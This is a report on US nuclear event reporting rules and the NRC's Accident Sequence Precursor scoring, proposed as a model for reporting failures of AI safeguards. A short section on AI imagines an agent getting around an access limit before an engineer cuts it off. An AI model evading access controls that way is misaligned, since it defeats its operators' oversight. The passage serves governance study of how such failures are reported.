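# Nuclear event reporting and accident precursor analysis as models for reporting AI misbehavior

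## How a nuclear plant can come close to an accident without releasing anything

In nuclear event reporting, operators of nuclear power plants tell a regulator about failures, errors and disturbances at their plants, including those that harm nobody. Accident precursor analysis estimates how close such an event came to a serious accident. In the United States, plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. They must report a badly degraded safeguard even when no radioactive material has escaped, and NRC analysts estimate how much the more serious reported events raised the chance of severe damage to the reactor's fuel. The two practices could serve as a model for AI governance because developers of advanced AI systems also depend on safeguards that can fail without causing immediate harm.

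### Barriers, safety functions and idle equipment

The danger in a power reactor comes from the radioactive material in its fuel. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists three principal safety barriers that hold this material in. The first is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that encase the ceramic uranium pellets. The second is the reactor coolant boundary, which consists of a heavy steel vessel with walls nine to twelve inches thick and the pipes that carry cooling water in and out. The third is the containment, a building of reinforced concrete and steel up to several feet thick that surrounds the other two. Radioactive material must get past all three barriers to reach the public.

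The barriers survive only if the plant keeps doing certain jobs, which engineers call safety functions: stopping the chain reaction, keeping water over the fuel, and carrying heat away after shutdown. Even after the chain reaction stops, the material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, which will eventually wreck the cladding without cooling water. For the important safety functions, a plant has redundant equipment, meaning more pumps or generators than the job needs. Most of the cooling systems run on electricity, so plants also keep emergency diesel generators in case the main supply fails.

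Nearly all of this equipment normally sits idle, so a standby pump that cannot start looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. A plant can therefore lose a large part of its protection while it generates electricity as usual, with all three barriers intact and every radiation monitor reading normal.

On 11 December 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were testing the two emergency feedwater pumps when they found that they had lost control of both. These pumps supply water to the steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor's cooling water, when the normal supply fails. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the governor on one pump was binding mechanically, and blown fuses had disabled the speed control on the other. Nobody outside the plant would have noticed anything, but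 if the normal water supply had failed while both faults were present, the crew would have had to quickly find another way to cool the reactor.

### Disturbances, hidden faults and the event tree

NRC analysts distinguish between initiating events and degraded conditions. An initiating event is a disturbance that could lead to an accident, such as a sudden reactor shutdown or the loss of electric power from outside the plant. A degraded condition is a safeguard that has failed or weakened when no such disturbance has occurred, like the pumps at Davis-Besse that December. Operators notice an initiating event at once because the plant's behavior changes, but a degraded condition can last for months before anyone finds it. Serious accidents usually require both a disturbance and the failure of the safeguards meant to handle it.

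*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as an engineering analysis that answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The simplest version stops at core damage, which the paper defines as fuel damage so severe that the radioactive material coming out of the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. Core damage happens inside the plant, and the containment may still hold all of that material in.

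Analysts lay out the possibilities in an event tree, a diagram that begins with one initiating event and forks wherever a safeguard can work or fail. For the loss of outside power, Siu and colleagues use an example frequency of 0.05 per year, or once every twenty years on average. The other figures here are round numbers chosen for illustration. The plant in this example has two diesel generators, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in fifty. If the two fail independently, both fail together one time in 2,500. When both fail, the crew has a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The tree then has three branches.

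| What happens after outside power is lost | Outcome | Times per year, generators in working order | Times per year, both generators broken and nobody aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | Core safe | 0.04998 | 0 |
| Both fail, crew restores power in time | Core safe | 0.000018 | 0.045 |
| Both fail, crew does not restore power in time | Core damage | 0.000002 | 0.005 |

With both generators working, this route leads to core damage about once in 500,000 years of operation. With one broken, the frequency rises fiftyfold, to once in 10,000 years, although the plant could still get through a power cut on the other generator. With both broken, it rises 2,500-fold, to once in 200 years. The plant releases nothing in any of these cases, but broken generators can bring it close to an accident even if the power never fails.

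Such numbers don't predict what will happen. Siu and colleagues compare them to the odds on a pair of dice, where seven is the most likely total but a player who knows this still doesn't know the next roll. They also concede that a PRA can leave out a scenario because nobody knew of it when the analysts built the model.

The calculation above also assumes that the two generators fail independently, but often they do not. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. On 5 November 1975, at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, resin beads leaked from a water purifier into the tank that supplied all the emergency feedwater pumps. The beads clogged the strainers of both electrically driven pumps. The plant also had a pump driven by a steam turbine, which would have helped in a power failure, but it drew from the same tank and its strainer clogged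 too.

Shared causes of this sort can make a combined failure much more likely than it would be if the machines failed independently. If only one in ten generator failures in the example comes from a cause that disables both machines, the chance of losing both rises roughly sixfold. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes the trouble the nuclear industry's early estimators had with shared causes. In the mid-1960s, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion per year. At the lower end, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first major accident. The Commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the huge error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

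### The case for studying near misses

*WASH-1400*, also called the Reactor Safety Study, was the first study to apply PRA to whole reactors at full scope. The NRC published it in October 1975, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. Safety work had until then concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought. In a large break, the pressure collapses and high-volume pumps can flood the core. In a small one, the reactor stays at high pressure while it slowly loses water, and operators have to rely on other pumps, which deliver less water at higher pressure.

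The study's executive summary claimed too much, and after complaints in Congress the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis to review the study. In its September 1978 report, the Lewis Committee praised the study's methods but criticized its treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error, and said it had understated its uncertainties. Early in 1979, Lewis told the Commission in person that the uncertainties were too large for him to learn anything useful about civilian reactors from the study. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

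The committee also proposed that the NRC take "potentially significant sequences and precursors", as they turned up in operation, and analyze them with the methods of *WASH-1400*, subject to peer review. A precursor is an event or condition that raises the estimated probability of an accident above a set threshold without causing it. Core damage is too rare for anyone to check a model by counting accidents, but the individual failures in an accident sequence happen much more often than the whole sequence. When a pump fails or a crew misreads a gauge, the event provides evidence about one part of the sequence. It may also reveal a kind of failure that the modelers had never considered.

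### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979

An event of this kind had already been recorded. On 24 September 1977, less than three months before the pump test, a false signal at Davis-Besse closed a valve and cut the flow of water to one of the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure, opened to let steam out. According to the NRC, the relief valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The stuck valve was in effect a small leak of the kind that *WASH-1400* had singled out.

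The operators' next actions turned out to matter more than the valve. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the water level in the pressurizer rose during the Davis-Besse event even as the pressure fell. Operators used that level to judge how much water was in the whole system. Apparently relying on it, they interfered with the high-pressure injection pumps, which were replacing the lost water and should have been left running. The event had no serious consequences. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and after about twenty minutes the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one.

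Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, like Davis-Besse. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to its steam generators failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A maintenance error also kept the auxiliary pumps from delivering water. The relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close, and the control room indicator led the crew to think it had closed. According to Bartel's timeline, the valve was still open about an hour later, the coolant was boiling, and steam was shaking the main circulation pumps. In the meantime, the operators had misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core eventually melted.

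Of the three barriers, the cladding failed and the coolant boundary was open at the valve. The containment worked. Some radiation got out in controlled releases, but the public received no significant dose. A rating based only on the release would have classed the worst accident in US commercial nuclear history as a minor event.

*WASH-1400* had been right about small leaks in general, but according to Bartel it had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and shut off pumps they needed. In fairness, the pressurized-water plant it modeled, Surry in Virginia, was of a different make from Three Mile Island. But the missing sequence had largely played out at Davis-Besse, in a reactor by the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, eighteen months before the accident. An analyst who asked what would have happened at Davis-Besse at full power, with the valve open for longer,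 would have roughly described the Three Mile Island accident.

On 9 February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, sent the company's licensing manager a memo titled *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He raised a "serious concern" that operators might stop the injection pumps after the first stage of a leak. He wrote that full injection had to continue until the pumps alone could make up for the heat coming from the core. Operators could have followed this clear instruction, but thirteen months later the crew at Three Mile Island cut back injection when they should have kept it running.

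Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 event, but neither sent guidance on it to the other utilities. The President's Commission concluded that the company and the agency had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for this situation. In January 1980, the Rogovin report, from the NRC's own special inquiry into the accident, called for "the systematic evaluation of operating experience" across the whole industry, by the utilities as well as by the NRC. Investigating each event as a matter for the plant where it happened had not been enough, and someone needed the ongoing job of working out what the same event would have done at other plants.

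The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program in response to the Lewis and Rogovin recommendations, and the program scores events by the probability of core damage. Its analysts later estimated that probability at about one in a thousand for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and about three in a hundred for the two inoperable pumps there that December. The ranking is a reasonable measure of how close the plant came to core damage, but a poor guide to which event other plants could learn more from, since operators at any similar reactor could make the same mistake the Davis-Besse operators made in September.

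### The same question for AI

In AI, the counterpart of core damage is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it. An AI safeguard is any measure a developer relies on to prevent or limit this, such as monitoring, access limits or the ability to shut a system down. If the software that monitors an AI agent stops recording for a month, and the agent does nothing harmful in that time, the developer has had a degraded condition, much like the pumps that failed their test. If instead the agent gets around an access limit and an engineer cuts it off twenty minutes later, the event looks more like the stuck valve, and other developers with similar systems would want to hear about it.

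It is unclear how much further the comparison holds. Reactor analysts have a fixed endpoint, core damage, and decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Loss of control is much less clearly defined, and AI systems change from month to month. The practical question is whether developers can report failed AI safeguards, and whether anyone can rank them, before those failures contribute to a catastrophe.

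## Writing the trigger: what US plants must report and how fast

US plants report to the NRC by telephone and in writing. The operator must call the agency's operations center about the more urgent events within one, four or eight hours, under section 50.72 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. It must also file a licensee event report (LER) within 60 days of discovery for a somewhat different list of events, under section 50.73, *Licensee event report system*. Both sections were in force in July 2026, and that September the NRC proposed to change how plants report events short of an emergency.

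The lists differ because the reports have different uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it needs prompt calls because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information quickly when the public is alarmed. An LER usually arrives too late for either purpose. It is more useful to engineers who want to know what failed, why, and what else was working at the time.

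### Calls within hours and reports within 60 days

Several triggers refer to a plant's Technical Specifications, the part of its license that sets operating limits, including which safety equipment must work and how long the reactor may run without it. Others refer to a train, a complete set of equipment that can do a safety job by itself, such as a pump with its valves, pipes and power supply. Most safety systems have at least two trains.

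| Event or condition | Telephone call | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| The operator declares an emergency | Right after it tells state or local agencies, and within 1 hour | None of its own |
| In an emergency, the crew departs from the Technical Specifications, as the rules allow | 1 hour | 60 days |
| The Technical Specifications force a shutdown | 4 hours from the start of the shutdown | 60 days, if the plant completes it |
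| The plant ran in a way its Technical Specifications prohibit | None of its own | 60 days |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system on a valid signal, or should have | 4 hours | 60 days, if the system started |
| The reactor protection system acts during a chain reaction | 4 hours | 60 days |
| Another listed safety system starts | 8 hours, if the signal was valid | 60 days; a call can replace the report if the signal was invalid |
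| The operator plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about a health, safety or environmental matter | 4 hours | None of its own |
| The plant or its principal safety barriers are seriously degraded | 8 hours | 60 days |
| An unanalyzed condition significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| A condition could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, if this was still so at discovery | 60 days |
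| One cause disables, or could have disabled, independent trains | None of its own | 60 days |
| A storm, fire, toxic gas or similar hazard threatens the plant or badly hampers its staff | None of its own | 60 days |
| A release, averaged over an hour, exceeds 20 times the regulatory concentration limits | None of its own | 60 days |
| A contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | 8 hours | None of its own |
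| The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or to communicate about one | 8 hours | None of its own |

Only one row depends on how much radioactive material has escaped. Most of the others concern equipment, procedures and operating limits, so a plant may have to call the NRC and file a report even when its radiation monitors read normal.

Under these rules, the stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 would have required a call within four hours, because the emergency pumps injected water into the reactor's cooling system. The words "or should have" mean that a crew that wrongly blocks the injection in such a case must still call. Running at only 9 percent power would not have excused the operator from filing an LER, which is required at any power level and however minor the component that started the trouble.

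The operator must keep reporting after the call. While the event lasts, it must immediately report any worsening, the results of its own assessments, and whether its countermeasures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep the line open if the NRC asks. The combination of rising water level and falling pressure at Three Mile Island would have been reportable under this requirement.

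### Serious damage to a barrier

The regulation does not define "seriously degraded", so in practice operators take the meaning from NUREG-1022, the NRC staff's guide to both rules. In September 2024 the staff replaced the guide's section on degraded and unanalyzed conditions with a supplement, *Event Report Guidelines*. The supplement is not legally binding, but it shows what the staff will accept and includes examples for all three barriers.

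In one example involving the cladding, radioactivity in a reactor's coolant suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods were leaking. After the reactor shut down for refueling, the level of iodine-131 in the coolant jumped from an average of 0.025 to 11.45 microcuries per milliliter. Inspectors then found about 300 rods with holes through the cladding, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from an earlier repair had lodged near the bottom of the assemblies and rubbed through the tubes. Most of the holes were no bigger than a pinhole, and the coolant boundary and the containment still stood between the leaking fuel and the public. The operator had to report the damage because it was widespread and far more rods had failed than expected.

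In the example for the coolant boundary, old gaskets had caused leaks at six flanges where the control rod drives attach to the reactor vessel. One flange had eroded and pitted. When workers removed the ring of nuts beneath it, they found that about half of one section had corroded away and two of the section's four bolt holes no longer gripped their bolts. The defect was reportable because it failed the acceptance standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose code governs the inspection of nuclear components. Leaking coolant did far worse damage to the vessel head at Davis-Besse, where workers found a deep cavity in 2002.

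The reporting threshold for the containment is a leak-rate limit in the plant's Technical Specifications. If a test shows that the whole building leaks faster than this limit, the operator must report it, even though the building's air contained nothing radioactive.

The criterion can also cover a barrier with no visible damage. Vessel steel is more brittle when cold, so plants have limits on the pressure they may apply at each temperature. If a pressure surge exceeds those limits at low temperature, the operator must report it even if the steel shows no crack.

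Some damage does not meet this criterion. For example, steam generators contain thin tubes that separate the reactor's coolant from the water that becomes steam, and these tubes are part of the coolant boundary. An operator who finds a tube worn enough to need repair does not have to report it under this criterion if the tubes remain strong enough and would not leak too much in an accident.

The phrase "seriously degraded" is workable because nuclear engineers already had measurable standards for most of what it covers. The reporting guidance uses ASME tables, leak limits and pressure curves that already exist for inspection and operation. Where there is no such standard, as with cladding failures from "unexpected factors", the operator has to use judgment. If an AI regulation copied the words "seriously degraded", developers would have little except judgment to go on unless somebody also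 wrote the standards.

### Conditions outside the safety analysis

Before a plant gets its license, engineers analyze how it would cope with a set of assumed faults and accidents. An unanalyzed condition is a state of the plant that their analysis did not cover. If such a condition significantly degrades safety, the operator must report it within eight hours, and again in writing.

The qualification matters because plants are in unanalyzed conditions fairly often. When the Commission adopted the rules in 1983, it noted that one safety component may be out of service for testing while another, unrelated one has an unrepaired fault. "Technically, this is an unanalyzed condition", the Commission wrote, but it did not want a report unless the components were functionally related or the combination significantly compromised safety. It also excluded minor variations in individual measurements and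 problems with single pieces of equipment. Operators may use engineering judgment and experience to decide whether an unanalyzed condition existed.

The 2024 supplement gives several examples of conditions that plants must report. Pockets of gas or steam could stop water from circulating through the core and carrying away heat. Similar pockets in an instrument line could give the crew a false reading, which is close to what happened with the water level at Three Mile Island. An operator may also discover that a system meant to tolerate the loss of any single component would have failed after losing one.

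Plants separate redundant trains so that one fire cannot destroy both. If the barrier between two trains is missing, the operator must report it, even if both trains work and pass every test, because the plant has lost the independence it was relying on. If fire wrap is missing from one train but the other train is in a different fire area, the two are still separated and the operator need not report it.

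A criterion triggered only by equipment failure would miss the first of these cases. To catch it, someone has to know what the original analysis assumed and notice that the plant no longer matches it.

### A safety function that could have failed

The rules also cover faults and errors that could have kept equipment from performing one of four safety functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing the remaining heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. Plants must report these problems even if the equipment wasn't needed at the time.

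In December 1977, both emergency feedwater pumps at Davis-Besse failed a test. Neither was under control, so the system could not have been relied on to remove heat. Under the present rules, the operator would have had to call the NRC within eight hours and file an LER, even though the normal water supply was working throughout.

Besides equipment failures, this criterion expressly covers procedural errors and the discovery of inadequate design, analysis, construction or procedures. An operator would seem to have a reportable condition if it found that its own instructions would have crews stop emergency injection too early, even if no crew had ever followed them. Bert Dunn described this danger in his 1978 memo.

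The main exclusion is that an operator need not report the failure of an individual component under this criterion if redundant equipment in the same system was working and available to do the job. This excludes most single-train failures. Without it, the NRC would presumably receive a report for every pump that failed to start.

The reporting threshold only loosely follows the size of the risk. In the example plant with two diesel generators, one broken generator raised the yearly chance of core damage from a power failure fiftyfold, but the operator would not have to report that alone as a lost safety function. If both were broken, the operator would have to report at once. The rule depends on whether a working train remained, which a shift supervisor can establish in minutes. A probability calculation would take longer, and the operator and the NRC could disagree about it.

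Some single-train failures are still reportable under the Technical Specifications, which limit how long a plant may run with a train out of service. If an operator discovers that a generator had been unable to start for months, the plant has almost certainly run in a prohibited condition, and the operator must file an LER within 60 days. That condition alone does not require a phone call. The reporting rules therefore account for the length of a hidden failure through a time limit set in advance for each piece of equipment.

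That route also has exclusions. An operator need not report a breach of a purely administrative requirement, or a late test if the equipment passed it. It also need not report a condition that was no longer prohibited when discovered because the NRC had already changed the specification.

### One cause that disables independent equipment

Two criteria in the LER rule deal with common-cause failures. One applies when a single cause has actually disabled two independent trains in one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. The Kewaunee event, in which resin beads disabled all three pumps, would meet this criterion. It would also have required a call within eight hours, because no pump was left to perform the safety function.

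The other criterion, which is broader, applies when a single cause could have prevented two or more trains in different systems from working. Suppose a mechanic uses the wrong grease on valves in two safety systems. One valve seizes during a test. The rest still move, but they would have seized in the heat of an accident. Only one component has failed, and each system may have another train that works. The operator would still have to report the mistake, because it could have disabled trains in both systems.

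This second criterion has exceptions for normal wear and for shared dependencies that are "a natural or expected consequence of the approved plant design". If the NRC approved a design in which two pumps draw cooling water from the same source, it would learn nothing new from a report that they share it. This exception is reasonable as long as whoever approved the design judged the dependency correctly.

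Neither criterion has a counterpart in the telephone rule. If a shared fault leaves the plant's safety functions intact, the NRC may not hear of it for 60 days, even when other plants have the same valves and grease. The delay matters mainly to those plants. The agency would have little reason to intervene at the first plant, so a call would serve neither of its two stated purposes.

### When the clock starts and how a report is withdrawn

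Deadlines are harder to set for hidden faults, because a crew knows exactly when a reactor trips but may discover a bad weld years after it was made. The rules therefore apply to events and conditions that occurred within three years before the date of discovery. A condition can be reportable even if it ended before anyone found it. If an operator learns from old test records that both trains of a cooling system were out of service for a week two years ago, it must still submit an LER.

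The telephone rule is narrower for a lost safety function, which requires a call only if the condition could still have prevented the function "at the time of discovery". But a degraded barrier or a significant unanalyzed condition requires a call even if it is already over, as long as it occurred within the three years.

The date of discovery is open to argument, because an engineer may see something odd on Monday and need a month to work out whether it is serious. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators who tried to count the deadline from when a condition occurred were prone to make notifications they later had to withdraw, more so for degraded and unanalyzed conditions than under the other criteria. The commission considered this an unwarranted burden on both the operators and itself. An operator withdraws a notification by contacting the operations center again and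 explaining why the event did not meet the criterion.

The 2024 supplement gives the example of a plant in cold shutdown whose workers were testing its fuel for leaks. They confirmed four leaks and suspected twelve more. The operator called the NRC after testing the twelve suspected leaks only once. Further tests, with help from the fuel's manufacturer, showed that none of the twelve was a leak and that radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel had caused the readings. The four real leaks did not amount to serious degradation, so the operator had not been required to report them.

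Under the supplement, that operator would not have called when it did. If a serious condition is obvious, discovery is when it occurs or when someone finds that it has occurred. If the condition needs further evaluation, discovery is when an evaluation confirming it is complete. An earlier analysis that found no problem does not count against the operator, and the reporting clock starts when the revised analysis finds one.

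This should reduce false alarms, but it also gives the operator considerable influence over when the reporting period starts. The supplement sets no deadline for the evaluation and says only that the effort should match the issue's potential safety significance. Under a literal reading of the definition, a condition that ended 35 months ago could also pass the three-year limit and stop being reportable if the evaluation took another two months. An operator would therefore have some opportunity to avoid a report, and the NRC would depend on its inspectors to notice. An AI developer would have even more opportunity under the same wording, because its evaluation of an odd result might take weeks and involve a good deal of discretion.

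### What a written report must contain

An LER begins with a short abstract, followed by a narrative of the event. The narrative must be clear to a reader who knows how commercial nuclear plants work but does not know this one. The operator must describe what the plant was doing beforehand, which equipment was already out of service and contributed to the event, when things happened, and which safety systems responded. For each failure, the operator must give the cause and mechanism, if known, and explain how it was discovered. If a root cause involves human performance, the operator must discuss the circumstances.

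Several of the required details are useful only for comparing the event with events at other plants. The report must give the manufacturer and model number of every component that failed, so an NRC analyst can look for the same part elsewhere. The operator must mention previous similar events, but only those it knows of at the same plant, so someone else has to notice when valves at plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania fail in the same way.

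The operator must also assess the safety consequences and state which other systems could have performed the same function as those that failed. An analyst needs this information to estimate how close the plant came to core damage. For this purpose, a report that two pumps had failed would be nearly useless if it left out whether a third was available.

When a failure disables a safety train, the operator must estimate the time from the discovery of the failure until the train returned to service. This figure is less useful for estimating the added risk, which depends on the whole exposure time, including any weeks or months before discovery. An analyst may be able to work out the earlier period from the dates in the narrative or the last successful test, but the rule does not require it as a separate figure. Designers of a new reporting system would do well to require estimates of the time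 both before and after discovery.

The report ends with the operator's planned corrective actions and the name of someone to call who knows about the event. If an event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC can demand more information in writing.

### How the NRC set the threshold in 1983 and 2000

The present structure dates from the summer of 1983. Until then, each plant's Technical Specifications had defined its "reportable occurrences". The LER rule replaced these definitions with one list for every plant, which made reports from different operators comparable.

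The rule on telephone calls followed a month later, partly to reduce the number of calls. In *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained that public comments and experience with the existing rule had shown a need for clearer criteria. It wanted early reports "only on those matters of value to the exercise of the Commission's responsibilities". So the NRC saw unnecessary calls as a burden from the beginning, even though the Three Mile Island accident was still recent.

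The Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended both rules in October 2000 with the same aim. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) was meant to reduce or eliminate the burden of reporting events of "little or no safety significance", while keeping reports of events that might require the agency to act or to answer public concern.

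While working on those amendments, the NRC had also proposed a contrasting criterion for individual components. An operator would have had to report a significantly degraded component if similar components in the plant could be expected to have the same problem. There is a good argument for this, since a shared fault usually appears in one component first, and a report at that stage could warn other operators before a second component fails.

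Such a requirement would have been difficult to apply because a plant has thousands of components, and nearly every worn part has others like it. For each one, an operator would have had to judge how far it had degraded and how likely the same degradation was to appear elsewhere, and inspectors could have questioned every judgment in hindsight. The requirement would also have fit poorly in a package meant to cut paperwork.

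The current rules do not include this criterion. A single component failure is still not reportable under the safety-function criterion when redundant equipment is available, and a shared cause is reportable only when it has disabled, or could have disabled, more than one train. The exclusion for normal wear also rules out much of what a component-level rule would have covered. The wrong grease in two systems is therefore reportable, but a suspicious crack in one pump may not be, even if a dozen pumps of the same model are running at other plants.

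### The industry's petition and the plan to drop six calls

On 2 August 2018 Bill Pitesa of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop requiring prompt notification of nonemergency events. His proposal would have eliminated every timed call in the table except the one for a declared emergency. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* records the agency's decision to consider the issues in a rulemaking.

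The petition concerned only the telephone rule. Operators would still have had to declare emergencies within the hour and file LERs within 60 days. One could argue that an operator would declare an emergency anyway if an event was serious enough to need the NRC's immediate help, and that a written report would be enough for any other event.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, operators may not recognize an emergency while it is happening, as the crew at Three Mile Island did not, and a routine call about an injection of cooling water gives someone outside the control room a chance to ask questions. Second, some events that require a call, such as losing most emergency communications or sending a contaminated worker to a hospital, do not by themselves require a written report, so without the call the NRC would have to learn of them some other way.

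Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommended removing six of the nonemergency notifications, clarifying the guidance for two, and leaving the rest unchanged (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2022). In their later paper on the proposed rule, the staff wrote that a notification could be dropped because it was not important to safety, because it did not require prompt action from the agency, or because the agency could track the event through an existing process. They also wanted to let operators report certain nonemergency events by other methods.

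According to staff slides from 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to leave unchanged the requirements that plants call within one hour of an emergency departure from the Technical Specifications and within four hours of a forced shutdown. It planned to drop the four-hour call for an injection of emergency cooling water.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have triggered this call. Under the staff's plan, the NRC might still have heard about such an event promptly on some other ground, and it would have received an LER anyway, since the amendments were to the telephone rule. The LER would probably have arrived soon enough to warn other plants. The NRC knew of the stuck valve long before the accident at Three Mile Island, and a call within four hours would not have supplied the guidance that other operators lacked. The better reason to keep the call is that an injection of emergency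 cooling water may be the start of an accident, and the NRC might want to be on the phone with the plant.

The NRC kept the requirement that operators call to report degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions. NRC staff had reviewed how often operators made and withdrew notifications under this criterion, and held a public meeting about it on 9 August 2023. They concluded that clearer guidance could address part of the industry's complaint, and issued the 2024 supplement separately to avoid waiting for the rulemaking. As a compromise, operators still had to call, but the reporting clock would start later and at a more predictable point.

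The rest of the plan moved slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had expected to send the Commission a proposed rule in May 2024 and a final one in February 2026. Their cost-benefit analysis describes a proposal to end some nonemergency calls and permit "alternative, technology-inclusive methods" for others. By September 2026 the telephone rule was part of a much larger revision.

### The September 2026 proposal

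That revision began in July 2025 under Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to modernize its regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported on 11 September that the proposal covers existing plants as well as new applicants, and ranges from earthquake design to the licensing of control-room staff. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it would keep strong safety margins while "eliminating unnecessary constraints".

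The NRC's list of changes has only one line on event reporting, in which the agency promises to update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear power plants. In two other lines, it promises to reduce the burden of routine reporting and recordkeeping and to clarify the reporting of defects and noncompliance. The NRC does not specify in the list which calls it would eliminate or whether it would change any of the criteria for LERs. The staff's earlier plan may not be a reliable guide to these details, because the new proposal has a different origin and a wider purpose.

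The schedule was tight. In February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed the proposal for publication in early May and the final rule for 23 November. The proposal came out about four months late, with 30 days for public comment. Part 53, a newer set of rules, complicates matters further because plants licensed under it have a parallel duty to telephone, set out in *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

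Critics in Congress have objected to the scale of the whole program rather than to its treatment of event reports. In a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they count 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and question whether the NRC has adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. They are particularly concerned about radiation protection, but they also ask the agency to list every requirement it has changed or expects to change, and to justify each one it has materially modified or eliminated.

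For event reporting, the justification should depend on which rule the NRC changes. If it drops the requirement for a telephone call but keeps the matching LER, the agency loses some chance to intervene and learns of the event up to 60 days later. If it drops a criterion for LERs, it may never receive the report, and the analysts who estimate how close each plant came to core damage would have one fewer kind of failure to study.

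## Screening and scoring the reports: the Accident Sequence Precursor program

On 23 December 2024, the operator of the South Texas Project filed an LER about a relief valve that had failed a test at Unit 1. About six months later, the NRC sent back its final estimate that the failed valve and other overlapping faults had added roughly three in a million to the chance of core damage. The estimate came from the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program. The program's reviewers screen out most LERs using written criteria, and its analysts score the more serious ones with a risk model of the plant concerned.

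The valve sits on the pressurizer, like the ones that stuck open at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but it failed to open when operators tried it on 5 October from the control room and from a backup panel. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, traces the failure to a loose fastener on the wire that fed the valve's solenoid, and dates it to November 2021, when workers installed a replacement part. For three years, the crew could not have opened the valve on command. If the steam generators had lost all their water supplies, the crew would have needed the valve for feed and bleed, which cools the core by pumping water into the reactor and letting it escape through the relief valves.

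The operator filed its report 79 days after the failed test, although the limit is 60 days from discovery. It presumably counted from a later date. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) dates the event to 22 October, and the sixtieth day after that was a Saturday.

### Discarding most of the reports

The Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, screens the reports first. According to the NRC, the laboratory fully reviews 100 to 200 LERs a year and leaves out those about security. A report passes this screening if it meets any of five criteria.

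One criterion covers unplanned reactor shutdowns with a complication, such as two or more control rods failing to insert or a backup feedwater train being out for maintenance. Another covers shutdowns that began with a disturbance known to threaten the core, including a loss of outside power, a ruptured steam generator tube or a coolant leak. A report also passes if even one train failed in a listed safety system, such as emergency power or emergency cooling. Pressurizer relief valves are on that list, so the South Texas report qualified. The remaining criteria cover any event that the reviewer thinks could have led to core damage, and any event for which the operator estimated the probability of core damage to be at least one in a million.

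The screening removes about 85 percent of LERs. It takes experience but no calculation, so it is probably the easiest part of the program to copy in a field without good risk models.

The criteria date from 1988 and have changed since. For events of the 1970s and 1980s, reviewers typically dropped failures that left redundant equipment working. Later analyses showed that the failure of a single train (one of a system's redundant sets of equipment) can exceed the precursor threshold, so the NRC thinks it undercounted precursors in those decades. The reporting rule still excludes most single-train failures, so an event can be serious enough to score without reaching the laboratory's reviewers.

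### Two kinds of score

An analyst who scores an event calculates one of two probabilities, depending on whether a disturbance actually occurred.

For a degraded condition such as the South Texas valve, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP). This is the probability of core damage that the fault added over the time it lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage frequency with the fault − baseline core damage frequency) × exposure time

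The frequencies are in expected accidents per year, so the exposure time has to be in years. The exposure time includes the period before anyone found the fault, which the outage time in the plant's own records typically leaves out.

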